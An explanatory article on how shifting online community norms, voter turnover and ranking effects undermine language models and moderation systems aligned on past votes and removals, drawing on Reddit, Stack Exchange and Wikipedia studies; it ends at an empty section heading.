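# How Changing Community Norms Affect Models Aligned on Past Acceptance Data

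## Community norms, acceptance data and distribution shift

Developers can use an online community's past votes on replies and its moderators' decisions to remove or keep posts to align language models that write replies there and moderation systems that screen posts. Aligning a model here means adjusting it until its output matches what members accept. But past votes and decisions don't change when the community's standards do, so a model that fits them well may apply a standard that members have since dropped.

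In a hypothetical woodworking forum, the early regulars prized bluntness. When a beginner posted a photograph of a cracked table leg, someone would answer that he had ignored the grain and should throw the leg out, and the answer would get forty upvotes. Some years later, members downvote an identical answer. The forum's owner has since installed a reply assistant, a language model trained on the early votes. It writes curt replies because they used to get upvotes, and it would still score very well on a test made from the old votes.

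### What a community norm is

A community norm is a shared expectation in a group about which behaviour its members approve, tolerate or penalise. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of AI-generated support in online health communities, describes these expectations as often implicit. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) separates explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people apply without any standard wording for them. The woodworking forum might have a posted rule against insults but none on how much to soften a correction, and members would still mostly agree on which replies were too harsh. A developer hopes to recover these unwritten norms from votes, since there is no rule text to copy.

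Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve of (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*). People easily confuse the two because what a group approves of is often also what its members do.

What people do can differ from what they approve of, though. In one experiment, Cialdini and colleagues watched 139 visitors return to their cars in a hospital parking garage, where each found a handbill under the windshield wiper. When the experimenters had littered the floor, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill; when they had cleaned it, 11% did. Among visitors who had just seen a stranger working for the experimenters drop a handbill, the gap was wider, at 54% against 6%. Presumably the visitors to the dirty garage disapproved of littering as much as the others, but they followed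 what other people appeared to do there.

A thread full of blunt replies may encourage more of them, as a littered floor encourages littering. Platform design probably strengthens this effect because metrics highlight what people do, as *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design* (2026) points out.

A community's norms can also differ from its members' private opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, explains that people conform to a norm because they expect others to conform and to think that they should too. It therefore argues that a norm is neither a pattern of behaviour nor a set of personal beliefs. People's expectations of each other can be wrong. The entry cites a survey in which every landlord said he would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Members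 of the woodworking forum could likewise privately dislike harshness and still upvote it because each supposes the rest enjoy it. If so, the votes would record the norm accurately but would be poor evidence of what the members wanted.

### What acceptance data records

Acceptance data is the record of how a community treated past contributions. The main signals do not all measure the same thing:

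- Votes show whether the members who bothered to vote liked a contribution, which partly means whether it sounded like the community: *Legends* (2020), a study of folklore on Reddit, cites earlier work in which posts closer to a forum's usual style met a better reception.
- Replies show that a contribution drew a response, and the response may be thanks or a furious correction.
- Persistence, meaning that a post stays up and its thread continues, shows that nobody with the power to remove it chose to, or that nobody noticed it.
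- Removal shows that a moderator judged a post to be over the line; *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView, treats the written rules behind such removals as injunctive norms.
- Moderator approval shows that someone checked a post and let it through, which is a decision about the minimum and says little about whether anyone liked it.

The signals available to a developer depend on the platform. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) describes a method for training on acceptance where nobody has labelled preferences. Gerard and Volkova used upvotes and comment depth for about 9.2 million Reddit posts, replies and retweets for Twitter, replies and thread continuation for specialist forums, and likes and reposts for the Russian network VKontakte. They warn against reading these signals as endorsement or consent,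 because they reflect the values of the people most able or willing to take part. The warning matters more for a repost of war footage, which is weak evidence of approval, than for an upvote on a recipe correction, which is fairly good evidence.

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) uses a cleaner record from a German newspaper whose professional community managers checked every comment before publication. Between November 2018 and June 2020, they rejected 16,850 of 256,173 comments, or about 6.5%. The dataset gives the date of every comment and includes the rejected ones, which researchers never see when they collect comments from a public website. However, the decisions were made by the newspaper's staff, and nobody asked readers what they considered acceptable.

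### Input shift and judgment shift

Write x for a post together with its context, and y for the community's judgment of it, say accepted or not accepted. The data a model learns from then follows a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is how often each kind of post appears, and p(y|x) is how likely the community is to accept a given post. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and a change in either factor can cause it.

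Input shift is a change in what people post, p(x), while the judgment of any given post stays the same. For example, the woodworkers buy laser cutters and start asking about them, but they judge answers by the same standards. Judgment shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that people judge the same post differently. The blunt reply about the table leg is an example.

Researchers who study changing data call input shift "virtual drift" and judgment shift "real drift" or "real concept drift", but their terminology is often inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for judgment shift alone, including conditional shift, permanent drift and population drift.

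Both judgment shift and input shift occur in comment moderation. Justen and colleagues write that judgment shift can follow a new hate-speech regulation or a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. In either case, moderators treat an identical comment differently from one month to the next. Justen and colleagues expect input shift to be more likely in their field, because the vocabulary and targets of abuse keep changing. That is plausible for abuse, since a newspaper would have rejected most of it in any year. It is less obviously true of manners on a hobby forum, where the wording of a curt reply can stay the same for a decade while opinions of it change.

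The overall acceptance rate can fall by the same amount whether the mix of replies changes or members' judgments do. Suppose half the replies on the woodworking forum are blunt and half are gentle, and members accept 80% of the blunt ones and 60% of the gentle ones. The overall acceptance rate is 70%. If blunt replies fall to a quarter of the total and judgments stay the same, the rate drops to 65%. It also drops to 65% if the mix stays the same but members accept only 70% of blunt replies. A model of p(y|x) from the old data would be as correct as before in the first case, but wrong about every blunt reply in the second.

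Judgment shift is harder to detect than a change in what people post about. A developer can spot a new topic, such as laser cutters, by reading the new posts. But detecting judgment shift typically requires labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, so someone has to supply fresh judgments.

Input shift can still cause errors even when no member has changed their mind. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes new data concentrated in part of the range a model has already seen from new data outside that range. Questions about laser cutters are the second kind. The old votes contain no judgments of answers to such questions, so the model has to extrapolate and may do so badly. Norms can also shift at the same time if laser owners bring their own to the community.

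### How fast judgments change

Changes also happen at different speeds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* defines the width of a drift as the distance between its starting point and its end point.

An abrupt change has a width of zero. For example, the woodworking forum's moderators post a civility rule on Monday morning, and by that afternoon they are deleting replies they would have allowed on Sunday.

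In a gradual change, the old and new standards coexist while a growing share of the data comes from the new one. For example, long-standing members of a forum might keep upvoting bluntness for two years while newer members downvote it and cast a larger share of the votes each month. Researchers call a change "incremental" when a single standard shifts little by little, as when every member grows slightly less tolerant each month. It would be hard to tell from vote totals alone which kind of change a forum was going through.

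A recurring change brings back a standard that had gone away. Each November the woodworkers hold a building contest where entrants ask for merciless criticism and members reward it, and in December everyone is polite again. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as the standard example of this kind of change. Because the change recurs, last November's votes on bluntness are probably the best available guide to next November, whereas old votes would mislead a developer after an abrupt and permanent change.

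### How a model learns from preferences

Much of the training that aligns language models uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one was preferred. The label comes from paid annotators or from a community's votes. Gerard and Volkova tested their method on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs Reddit responses and uses members' votes to determine which was preferred. Its ChangeMyView portion has about 38,000 training pairs. On the woodworking forum, a blunt and a gentle answer to the question about the cracked table leg would make one pair. In the notation above, x is now the prompt with both answers, and y is the label.

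To get from labels to something a model can learn, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a score r, which stands for how well people receive it, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

p(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both responses' scores doesn't change it.

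Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it from preference pairs. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where a is the response people preferred and b is the other. This loss is large when the model scores b above a. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted a reward model in this general way to people's comparisons of short segments of an agent's behaviour. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

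Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the second stage just described and noticed that its ideal solution has an exact formula. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward of a response through the language model itself, as the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. For a prompt q, a preferred response a and a rejected response b, what remains is this loss, averaged over the pairs:

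loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q) ) − β log( π(b|q) / π_ref(b|q) ) )

Here π(a|q) is the probability that the model in training gives to response a given q, π_ref is the starting model's probability for the same response, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Lowering the loss makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

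None of these formulas contains a date. Rafailov and colleagues assume "a static dataset of comparisons", and the derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) follows the same steps. If a developer shuffled the timestamps on all the woodworkers' votes, the loss would not change. DPO does give some pairs more influence than others during training, but the weight depends on how badly the model currently misorders a pair, so a pair from the forum's first year can have as much influence as one from last week.

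*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed score with one that varies over time. According to the paper, the standard methods treat a real change in preferences as label noise. If voters chose the blunt answer in an early pair and the gentle one in a late pair, the assistant would be trained on two conflicting answers to the same question, as if one group of voters had been careless.

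## How accepted behaviour changes in online communities

Much of the evidence on changing norms online comes from written rules, because archives keep old copies of them. Researchers often use Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community, or subreddit, and post its rules in a sidebar. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved copies of those sidebars since Reddit's early years.

A community's rules only partly reflect its norms, but a rule change has an approximate date, so researchers can compare it with other events at the time.

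### Growth and decline

Bigger Reddit communities tend to have more rules. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits between April 2018 and December 2023. Communities with fewer than ten posts and comments a day had 4.32 rules on average, while those with more than 10,000 a day had 9.26. This compares different communities, so it doesn't show that growth makes a community add rules. The large ones might have had many rules from the start.

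In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) gathered 10,183 snapshots of the rule pages of 2,281 subreddits, from January 2011 to July 2023, and sorted the rules into twelve categories such as harassment, spam and formatting. To find out why communities adopt rules, they took pairs of active subreddits in each month and used a regression to estimate the chance that one would adopt a rule the other already had. The predictors were the size and age of both communities, the similarity of their topics, and whether they shared users or moderators.

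Larger communities were more likely to adopt every type of rule. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of active users multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.7 for formatting rules and about 1.3 for harassment rules. The association held after Van Koevering and colleagues controlled for shared moderators, shared users and topic, so larger communities weren't simply copying their neighbours more. The researchers favour the explanation that informal correction stops working in large groups. For example, taking a rude newcomer aside can work in a woodworking community of a few dozen people, but not in one of a few hundred thousand.

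Interviews with people who write community rules give some idea of how accepted behaviour changes. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2022 with 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-run wikis and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. One leader ran a wiki that documented fashions and trends. When newcomers began to write articles about their own style, the moderators banned such articles because they made the wiki less reliable as a reference. Presumably one such article would have done little harm, and the moderators acted because there were many.

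Communities can loosen their standards when activity declines. After a television series ended, activity fell in a subreddit about it, and the moderators discussed allowing fan fiction and memes to keep people posting. Another leader relaxed some requirements after members complained of feeling suffocated. In cases like these, members' tastes may not have changed. The moderators had fewer posts to choose from and could be less selective.

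### The drift towards more rules

Van Koevering and colleagues also grouped communities into seven types, which they call governance regimes, based on their combinations of rules. These range from Minimalist, with hardly any rules, to Strict Regulation, which covers formatting, spam, relevance and moderators' powers. In each year from 2011 to 2013, Minimalist communities made up 37% to 51% of those whose rules first appeared in the archive. By 2016, new communities increasingly started with a ready-made set of rules on civility or content.

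Existing communities tended to add rules too. Van Koevering and colleagues measured how much rulebooks changed between consecutive snapshots using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two rulebooks contain the same mix of categories and 1 when they share none. They counted 4,717 large changes, defined as a distance of at least 0.5. Of these, 2,691 were replacements, in which a community kept a rulebook but changed at least half of its composition. Another 1,522 were new rulebooks, and 504 were purges that removed every rule, typically because moderators were protesting or had abandoned the community.

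They call the overall pattern a ratchet, meaning that rules accumulate more easily than they disappear. About 52% of replacements increased the number of rules, and the most common result was one extra rule. Replacements added rules on average in every year except 2018 and 2011, which had only 28 replacements. Communities also moved to a heavier regime more often (1,160 moves) than to a lighter one (796).

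They call the trend "irreversible", which seems too strong. About 40% of replacements shortened the rulebook, and about 40% of moves between regimes went towards lighter regulation. A developer who assumed that communities only get stricter would often be wrong. Longer rulebooks also don't necessarily mean that members tolerate less, since a moderator can split one broad rule into three specific ones without removing any more posts.

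### Which rules change most

To compare how often different kinds of rules change, Van Koevering and colleagues defined a measure of volatility. Let c(s, t, k) be the number of rules of category k in subreddit s in month t. The volatility of the category is

V_k = Σ |c(s, t, k) − c(s, t−1, k)| / Σ c(s, t, k)

where both sums run over all subreddits and months. The numerator counts changes in the number of rules, and the denominator counts how many rules of that category appeared across all the snapshots.

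Suppose the woodworking forum adds one civility rule and keeps it for ten monthly snapshots. One change divided by ten appearances gives 0.1. If the forum adds a rule about bans and drops it the next month, two changes divided by one appearance gives 2. A category can therefore score above 1 if its rules are often dropped soon after they are added.

| Category | Changes | Appearances | Volatility |
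|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enforcement | 2,710 | 2,499 | 1.084 |
| Other | 8,420 | 8,618 | 0.977 |
| Political arguments | 721 | 824 | 0.875 |
| Hate speech | 1,237 | 1,508 | 0.820 |
| Upvotes and reporting | 1,263 | 1,551 | 0.814 |
| Sexual or gory content | 1,575 | 2,006 | 0.785 |
| Posting personal information | 1,134 | 1,464 | 0.775 |
| Formatting and tags | 4,596 | 6,175 | 0.744 |
| Reposts and spam | 3,042 | 4,145 | 0.734 |
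| Advertising | 3,933 | 5,362 | 0.733 |
| Harassment and civility | 5,093 | 7,243 | 0.703 |
| Off-topic or low-effort posts | 9,361 | 13,394 | 0.699 |

Rules about enforcement changed most, while rules about relevance and civility changed least. Van Koevering and colleagues conclude that communities have less trouble deciding what to regulate than how to enforce their rules. Rules on politics and hate speech fell in between, and the researchers suggest that moderators keep revising these to deal with contested cases.

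The ranking is probably more reliable than the values. The archive averages between four and five snapshots per subreddit over more than twelve years, so snapshots must often be much more than a month apart. Leibmann and colleagues, who used communities with at least one snapshot every six months, found that a set of rules went 378 days on average without a change. If most rules last about a year, true monthly volatility should be far below 0.7.

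Errors in sorting the rules could also inflate the numbers. A language model assigned the categories, and it matched the majority view of three human coders on 67% of a test sample. The human coders disagreed with each other about as much. If a moderator reworded a rule without changing its substance and the model put the new version in a different category, the measure would count a deletion and an addition.

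The low score for civility rules is also weaker evidence of stable norms than it looks, because the measure counts rules and doesn't capture how moderators apply them. "Be civil" could stay in the woodworking forum's sidebar for ten years while the moderators came to treat "throw the leg out" as uncivil. Van Koevering and colleagues acknowledge that two communities with identical codes may enforce quite different norms. The same is true of a single community at different times.

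### Moderators and neighbouring communities

Many moderators look after more than one community, and some rules seem to spread with them. In a regression by Van Koevering and colleagues, the odds of adopting an off-topic rule were about 2.3 times as high when communities shared a moderator, while the odds of adopting a harassment rule were only about 0.4 times as high. The researchers suggest that moderators can reuse a rule about staying on topic almost anywhere, but need to adapt rules about how members treat each other to the community. They couldn't observe moderators passing rules on, so they inferred the spread from who moderated where and when.

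Communities with similar topics also tended to adopt each other's rules on relevance and spam, but not their rules on harassment. Sharing users was never significantly associated with more adoption, and it was associated with less for seven of the nineteen rules and regimes tested. Someone who belongs to both a woodworking forum and a metalworking forum therefore doesn't seem to make the two forums' rules more alike. If standards of behaviour are this specific to each community, a developer should be wary of filling gaps in one forum's acceptance data with votes from another forum on the same subject.

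A change of moderators can shift standards within one community. The founder of a wiki in Kiene and colleagues' interviews returned after six months away, decided that the rules had become too lax, and changed them without consulting the other administrators. In a community for exchanging goods by post, members voted in new leaders because the old ones had done nothing about scams, and the new leaders immediately required photographs to verify trades. Removal data would show a stricter standard in both cases, although the photograph requirement probably reflected what members wanted and the wiki's new rules may have reflected only what the founder wanted.

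### Platforms, outside events and new technology

The company that runs a platform can change many communities at once. Reddit redesigned its site in May 2018, and Van Koevering and colleagues found that communities then became more likely to adopt several kinds of rules. The odds of moving to the Basic Civility regime were about 3.6 times as high as outside the periods they singled out, and the odds of adopting rules on politics were about eight times as high. But 2018 was also the only major year in which rewritten rulebooks got shorter, by 1.3 rules on average. The researchers suggest that moderators used the redesign to remove rules that no longer suited the site.

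In June 2020 Reddit introduced a new policy on hate speech and banned the subreddit r/The_Donald. Afterwards, the odds that a community would adopt a rule against hate speech from another community fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Rules against harassment also spread more slowly, while the Basic Civility regime spread faster. Van Koevering and colleagues attribute the slowdown to communities having less need for their own rule once Reddit enforced one for everybody. If they are right, tolerance for hate speech was falling across the site while communities were adopting local rules against it more slowly.

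The pattern differed again after the American election of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, when no regime spread significantly faster and several kinds of rules spread more slowly. All these estimates compare periods on Reddit, without a comparable platform that had no redesign or ban, so other events in the same months could have contributed to the differences.

Online communities may also change their rules in response to events unrelated to platform policy. Van Koevering and colleagues observed a burst of rulebook changes in early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The timing suggests a connection, but the spike alone can't show which communities were reacting to the war.

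The pandemic provides an example with a clearer mechanism, in which a change in what people posted changed how moderators judged each post. A subreddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that at one point members were posting about COVID-19 every 15 to 20 seconds. The moderators confined the subject to a single thread, so a separate post that would have been acceptable earlier now broke the rules. The number of posts was reason enough for the restriction, even if nobody thought worse of the articles in them.

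New technology can raise questions that a community has never had to answer. Van Koevering and colleagues cite *AI Rules?* (Lloyd et al., 2025) as evidence that rules on AI-generated content spread rapidly across Reddit. Under a ban on such content, whether a post is acceptable depends on how it was made as well as what it contains. Moderators could then remove one of two identical answers about a cracked table leg and keep the other, and a model that reads only the text couldn't predict which. If the woodworking forum adopted a ban like this, the reply assistant's answers would break the rules however well they suited members' tastes.

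### Why a new rule may describe an old norm

Moderators often write down what they already do, so a norm may have changed before the date of the rule. One subreddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that the team rewrote its rules "based off of how we actually have been applying them". A wiki leader described a major revision as an attempt to consolidate the unwritten rules.

Suppose the woodworking forum's moderators have removed cruel replies for three years and finally add a rule against them in March. A developer who assumes the norm changed in March and discards everything older loses three years of good examples. The developer could avoid this mistake by comparing removals before and after the rule was added. If moderators removed the same kinds of replies at the same rate in both periods, the rule probably recorded an existing norm.

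Rules can also be written for people outside the community. Fediverse administrators can block one another's servers, so a new administrator has a reason to look responsible. Several told Kiene and colleagues that they had copied rules from mastodon.social, the largest and one of the oldest servers, and some had copied another community's entire rulebook without ever changing it. Such a rulebook gives some evidence of what other servers' administrators expect, but rather little evidence of how the new server's members will judge a post.

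Other leaders wrote rules to distinguish their community from a similar one. The leader of a subreddit for IT professionals required posts to be relevant to the profession because newcomers kept asking for help with their computers. The regulars had probably never wanted those questions, but more people had started asking them, and the rule explained the existing standard to newcomers.

New rules may also reassure members that somebody is in charge. Leibmann and colleagues examined 6,645 cases in which a community added a rule, and measured how members talked about the moderators in the year before and the year after. At first, the share of positive comments rose by 0.61 percentage points and the share of negative ones fell by 0.77. The improvement wore off after about six months. They speculate that members were partly responding to the rule as a sign of attention, and that this response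 faded as the rule became familiar.

It is hard to say how many rule edits only record a norm that already existed. Leibmann and colleagues could see when rules changed but not why. Kiene and colleagues could ask why, but they interviewed only leaders, chosen from communities with similar rules, and they present their conclusions as untested. Leaders may also prefer to say they were following the community when they were changing it.

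### What members rewarded in 2016 and 2022

Upvotes come mostly from ordinary members rather than the moderators who write the rules. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) compared highly upvoted comments from 2016 and 2022 in 80 subreddits. They took 100 comments per subreddit from each year, 16,000 in total, all scoring above the 95th percentile in their community. They gave the language model GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three traits that might explain the upvotes. They then grouped similar traits into values such as humour, nostalgia and helpfulness.

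In r/2007scape, a subreddit about the online game Old School RuneScape, researchers found nine values in 2016 and eleven in 2022. Agreement and insight dropped off the list, and expertise, respect, passion and critical perspective joined it. The other seven values, including humour, nostalgia and helpfulness, appeared in both years. In r/TwoXChromosomes, which centres on women's perspectives, all twelve values from 2016 appeared again in 2022, along with one new value, authenticity. This suggests that two communities on the same platform can change by very different amounts over the same six years.

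Goyal and colleagues say they can't quantify the change because their samples may have missed some values. This problem is serious for a single community. If one in a hundred of its highly upvoted comments displays some value, a random sample of 100 will miss that value about 37% of the time. A rare value could therefore seem to appear or disappear by chance.

Some differences across all 80 communities look too large to be due to chance alone. Nostalgia appeared in 53 subreddits in 2016 and 27 in 2022, and social commentary fell from 43 to 25. But the method may account for part of these drops. GPT-4o produced 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022, and Goyal and colleagues grouped each year's keywords separately, so a comment that counted as nostalgic in 2016 might have received a more specific label in 2022. Two people checked a sample of 160 comments from 2022 and judged that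 77% of the values the model had listed were present.

The behaviour that community rules require also differs from the behaviour that members upvote. Leibmann and colleagues found rules about respect for others in 72% of communities. Goyal and colleagues used older models to score comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, then compared comments with high and low vote scores. Among the subreddits with a statistically significant result, friendlier comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in about 76% of cases in 2016 and 82% in 2022.

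Members of those communities didn't necessarily want rudeness. A rule about respect sets a minimum, and among replies that meet it, a joke may get more votes than a kind word. A developer who saw civility rules spreading and concluded that votes had shifted the same way could easily be wrong. A reply assistant for the woodworking forum might need removals to learn which replies are too cruel, and votes to learn which of the rest people enjoy.

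### Norms that last

Some communities have kept their norms for many years. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, studied 1,976 pages where editors of the English-language Wikipedia set out and discussed how to behave. These included 56 official policies, 113 guidelines, and many more essays and unsuccessful proposals. Editors had created more than half of the policies and guidelines by May 2005, when Wikipedia had less than a fifth as many active editors as it would at its peak in March 2007. By that peak, they had created over 80%. Most people who edited Wikipedia under these norms had no part in creating them.

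Heaberlin and DeDeo measured each page's importance by how often a reader would land on it by following links at random, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping to some other page instead. The correlation between pages' scores in 2001 and 2015 was 0.87, and from one year to the next it was always above 0.9. New pages kept appearing, but they didn't displace early ones such as those on neutrality and verifiability.

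This shows that the same principles stayed prominent, but editors may still have changed how they judged articles. Editors can rewrite a policy page without changing its place in the network, and they can interpret an abstract principle in different ways. Editors in 2001 and 2015 could have agreed that articles must be verifiable but disagreed about whether a particular source was good enough. A model trained on old editing decisions might therefore fail even though the principle behind them had survived.

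The Wikipedia evidence also says little about what happens to everyday manners when the membership changes. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied this in political subreddits that had kept distinctive levels of toxic comments. They compared four explanations for the stability:

- People may join communities whose manners already suit them.
- Newcomers may learn the local manners before they first comment.
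- They may learn after they start commenting.
- Those who don't fit in may leave.

Learning before the first comment mattered most. Newcomers' first comments differed from what they had written in other subreddits and nearly matched the toxicity of the community they were joining. They continued to post toxic comments elsewhere at their previous rates, so they hadn't become politer or ruder in general. Presumably they had read some of the new community's threads and noticed how people talked.

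A forum can therefore replace many of its members without changing its manners, as long as newcomers read before they post. In the woodworking forum, a patient newcomer might read a few old threads, conclude that bluntness is the custom, and tell a beginner to throw the leg out. The old threads would then help preserve the norm among people who had never voted on them.

However, Rajadesingan and colleagues chose communities whose toxicity levels were already stable, so their findings help explain how a norm lasts but can't show how often norms last. Newcomers may also adapt less when they arrive in large numbers, since much of what they read will come from other newcomers. Toxicity is a measure of what people write, and a newcomer who imitates the local tone may still vote against it. Even in voting data, a change in who votes can look like a change in what members think.

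### How a stable norm can change suddenly

If members follow a norm only because they wrongly believe that others support it, the norm may collapse quickly once enough of them see others object. A small group that objects regardless of what anyone else does can start the collapse.

Ten regulars on the woodworking forum might all dislike harsh replies but object at different points. Two would object regardless of what others did, two more after seeing two people object, three more after seeing four, and the last three after seeing seven. The first two objections would therefore raise the total to four, then seven, then ten, and the forum would no longer accept harsh replies.

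Now suppose that one of the first two is slightly more cautious and waits to see two objections before objecting. Only one person objects, nobody joins in, and harsh replies continue. The members' private opinions are the same in both versions. Sociologists call this a threshold model, and it shows how one person's caution can decide whether a committed minority changes the norm.

The example is much simpler than a real forum because it assumes that everyone sees every objection, nobody argues back, and people don't change their minds after objecting. On a site that shows only the total score, forty upvotes and ten downvotes appear as 30, so members who would join a protest may never learn that it has begun. A developer also can't infer the thresholds from past votes, because a regular who would object after seeing one more objection and a regular who loves harsh replies may both have upvoted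 the same reply.

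## Separating a changed norm from changes in posts, voters and records

An acceptance rate can fall because of input shift or judgment shift, as the earlier example of blunt and gentle replies showed. It can also fall because different people vote, or because the platform changes how it displays posts or keeps records. A developer who sees only the falling rate can't tell which of these caused it.

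| What changed | Example from the woodworking forum | Data needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| What people post | Blunt replies become crueller | Text of the replies |
| Who judges | Newcomers cast more of the votes | Who cast each vote |
| How each person judges | Veterans tire of bluntness | Repeated judgments by the same people |
| What the platform displays and records | The site starts sorting replies by score | Display order, vote times and removal logs |

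A formula can represent the first three. Let p(x) be the share of posts of kind x, w(g|x) the share of votes on those posts that come from group g, and a(x, g) the rate at which that group accepts them. The overall acceptance rate is

A = Σ_x p(x) Σ_g w(g|x) a(x, g)

The inner sum is the community's p(y|x), so judgment shift can come from a change in w, in a, or in both.

The formula assumes that people judge each post on its own merits and that the archive keeps every judgment. In practice, votes also depend on where a post appears on the page and which earlier votes people can see, and some posts and decisions never reach the archive.

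### New voters with old opinions

Suppose the woodworking forum's veterans accept 70% of blunt replies and its newcomers accept 30%. At first veterans cast 75% of the votes, so the acceptance rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. If newcomers keep arriving until veterans cast only 37.5% of the votes, the rate falls to 0.375 × 70% + 0.625 × 30% = 45%, although nobody has changed their mind.

This is a change in the community's norm, even though each member judges blunt replies exactly as before. Someone who posts a blunt reply should expect a colder reception than before, and the reply assistant should take that into account because today's voters will judge its answers.

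The difference matters for predicting how the rate will change. If the newcomers came for a single building contest and then leave, the rate should return to about 60%. It wouldn't if the veterans themselves had grown tired of bluntness. The veterans' old votes also remain good evidence of what veterans think, so a developer might want to give them less weight rather than discard them.

It is harder to tell whether a norm has changed when the voters change but the membership doesn't. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a study of Reddit, roughly estimates that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view. On a forum with 20,000 daily visitors, that would be 50 people. If twenty veterans stopped voting but kept reading and replying, the acceptance rate could fall noticeably, even though a blunt reply would still have the same readers to please or offend.

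### How ranking affects votes

People tend to vote for what they see first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) studied this on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The network listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, and in random order after that. The paper compared votes on tied answers before and after the switch and found that even a slightly higher position could raise an answer's chance of getting the vote by up to 30% compared with random order.

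Older answers would therefore have lost votes after the switch even if voters thought no worse of them. If a site's older answers were also blunter, a developer looking at votes from 2008 to 2010 might have concluded that the site's members were turning against bluntness.

Burghardt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which paid workers chose the best of two or eight real answers to a question about English. Each worker saw the answers in a random order, either without scores or with made-up scores, highest at the top. With eight answers, workers preferred those near the top even when they saw no scores. The preference was stronger when they saw scores, and the top four answers then got about 68% of the choices.

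Hiding scores would therefore reduce the effect of ranking but probably not remove it. The size of the effect also depends on the thread. With only two answers and no scores, workers chose the second more often than the first, which Burghardt and colleagues couldn't explain. The workers weren't members of the site, and members who know the subject may rely less on an answer's position.

Real sites often sort answers by score, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its score. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to do so for several Stack Exchange sites using instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects votes only through the influence under study. To estimate the effect of an answerer's reputation, for example, they tried using the total views of the questions that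 person had answered as an instrument. Answering popular questions earns reputation but, they argue, doesn't directly affect the votes on another answer.

Compared with this method, ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, presumably because a good answer attracts both early and late votes. These estimates depend on the instruments having no other connection with votes, which can't be confirmed from the data. For example, people who choose popular questions might also write better answers.

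### How earlier votes affect later ones

Experiments that add random votes give more direct evidence. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, giving randomly chosen Reddit posts a single upvote raised their final scores on average. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a similar experiment that varied the delay before the extra vote from zero to one hour. The effect of an upvote faded as the delay grew, and an extra vote on a comment made no detectable difference after half an hour. The researchers judged the fading from p-values, which depend on the number of posts as well as the size of the effect, so the half-hour limit is approximate.

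A reply's score can therefore depend on who is online in its first few minutes. If the woodworking forum's veterans switched from reading new threads in the morning to reading them in the evening, newcomers would cast more of the early votes, which might influence later ones. The final scores could then change more than the mix of voters did.

Influence between voters may help them find good content. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared people who voted one after another with people who voted independently on explanations in online courses. In an art course, the sequential voters concentrated their votes on fewer explanations, which the researchers suggest helped people find good ones more efficiently. A developer who tried to remove all influence between voters might therefore remove useful information.

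Still, scores can be a poor guide to what people would choose on their own. Dev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which players of an online game chose between the images in each of 400 pairs without seeing scores or rankings. Reddit scores didn't predict those choices very well. Some of the mismatch could have come from differences between the game's players and Reddit's voters, so the study doesn't show how much was due to displaying scores and rankings.

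### Deletion and enforcement effort

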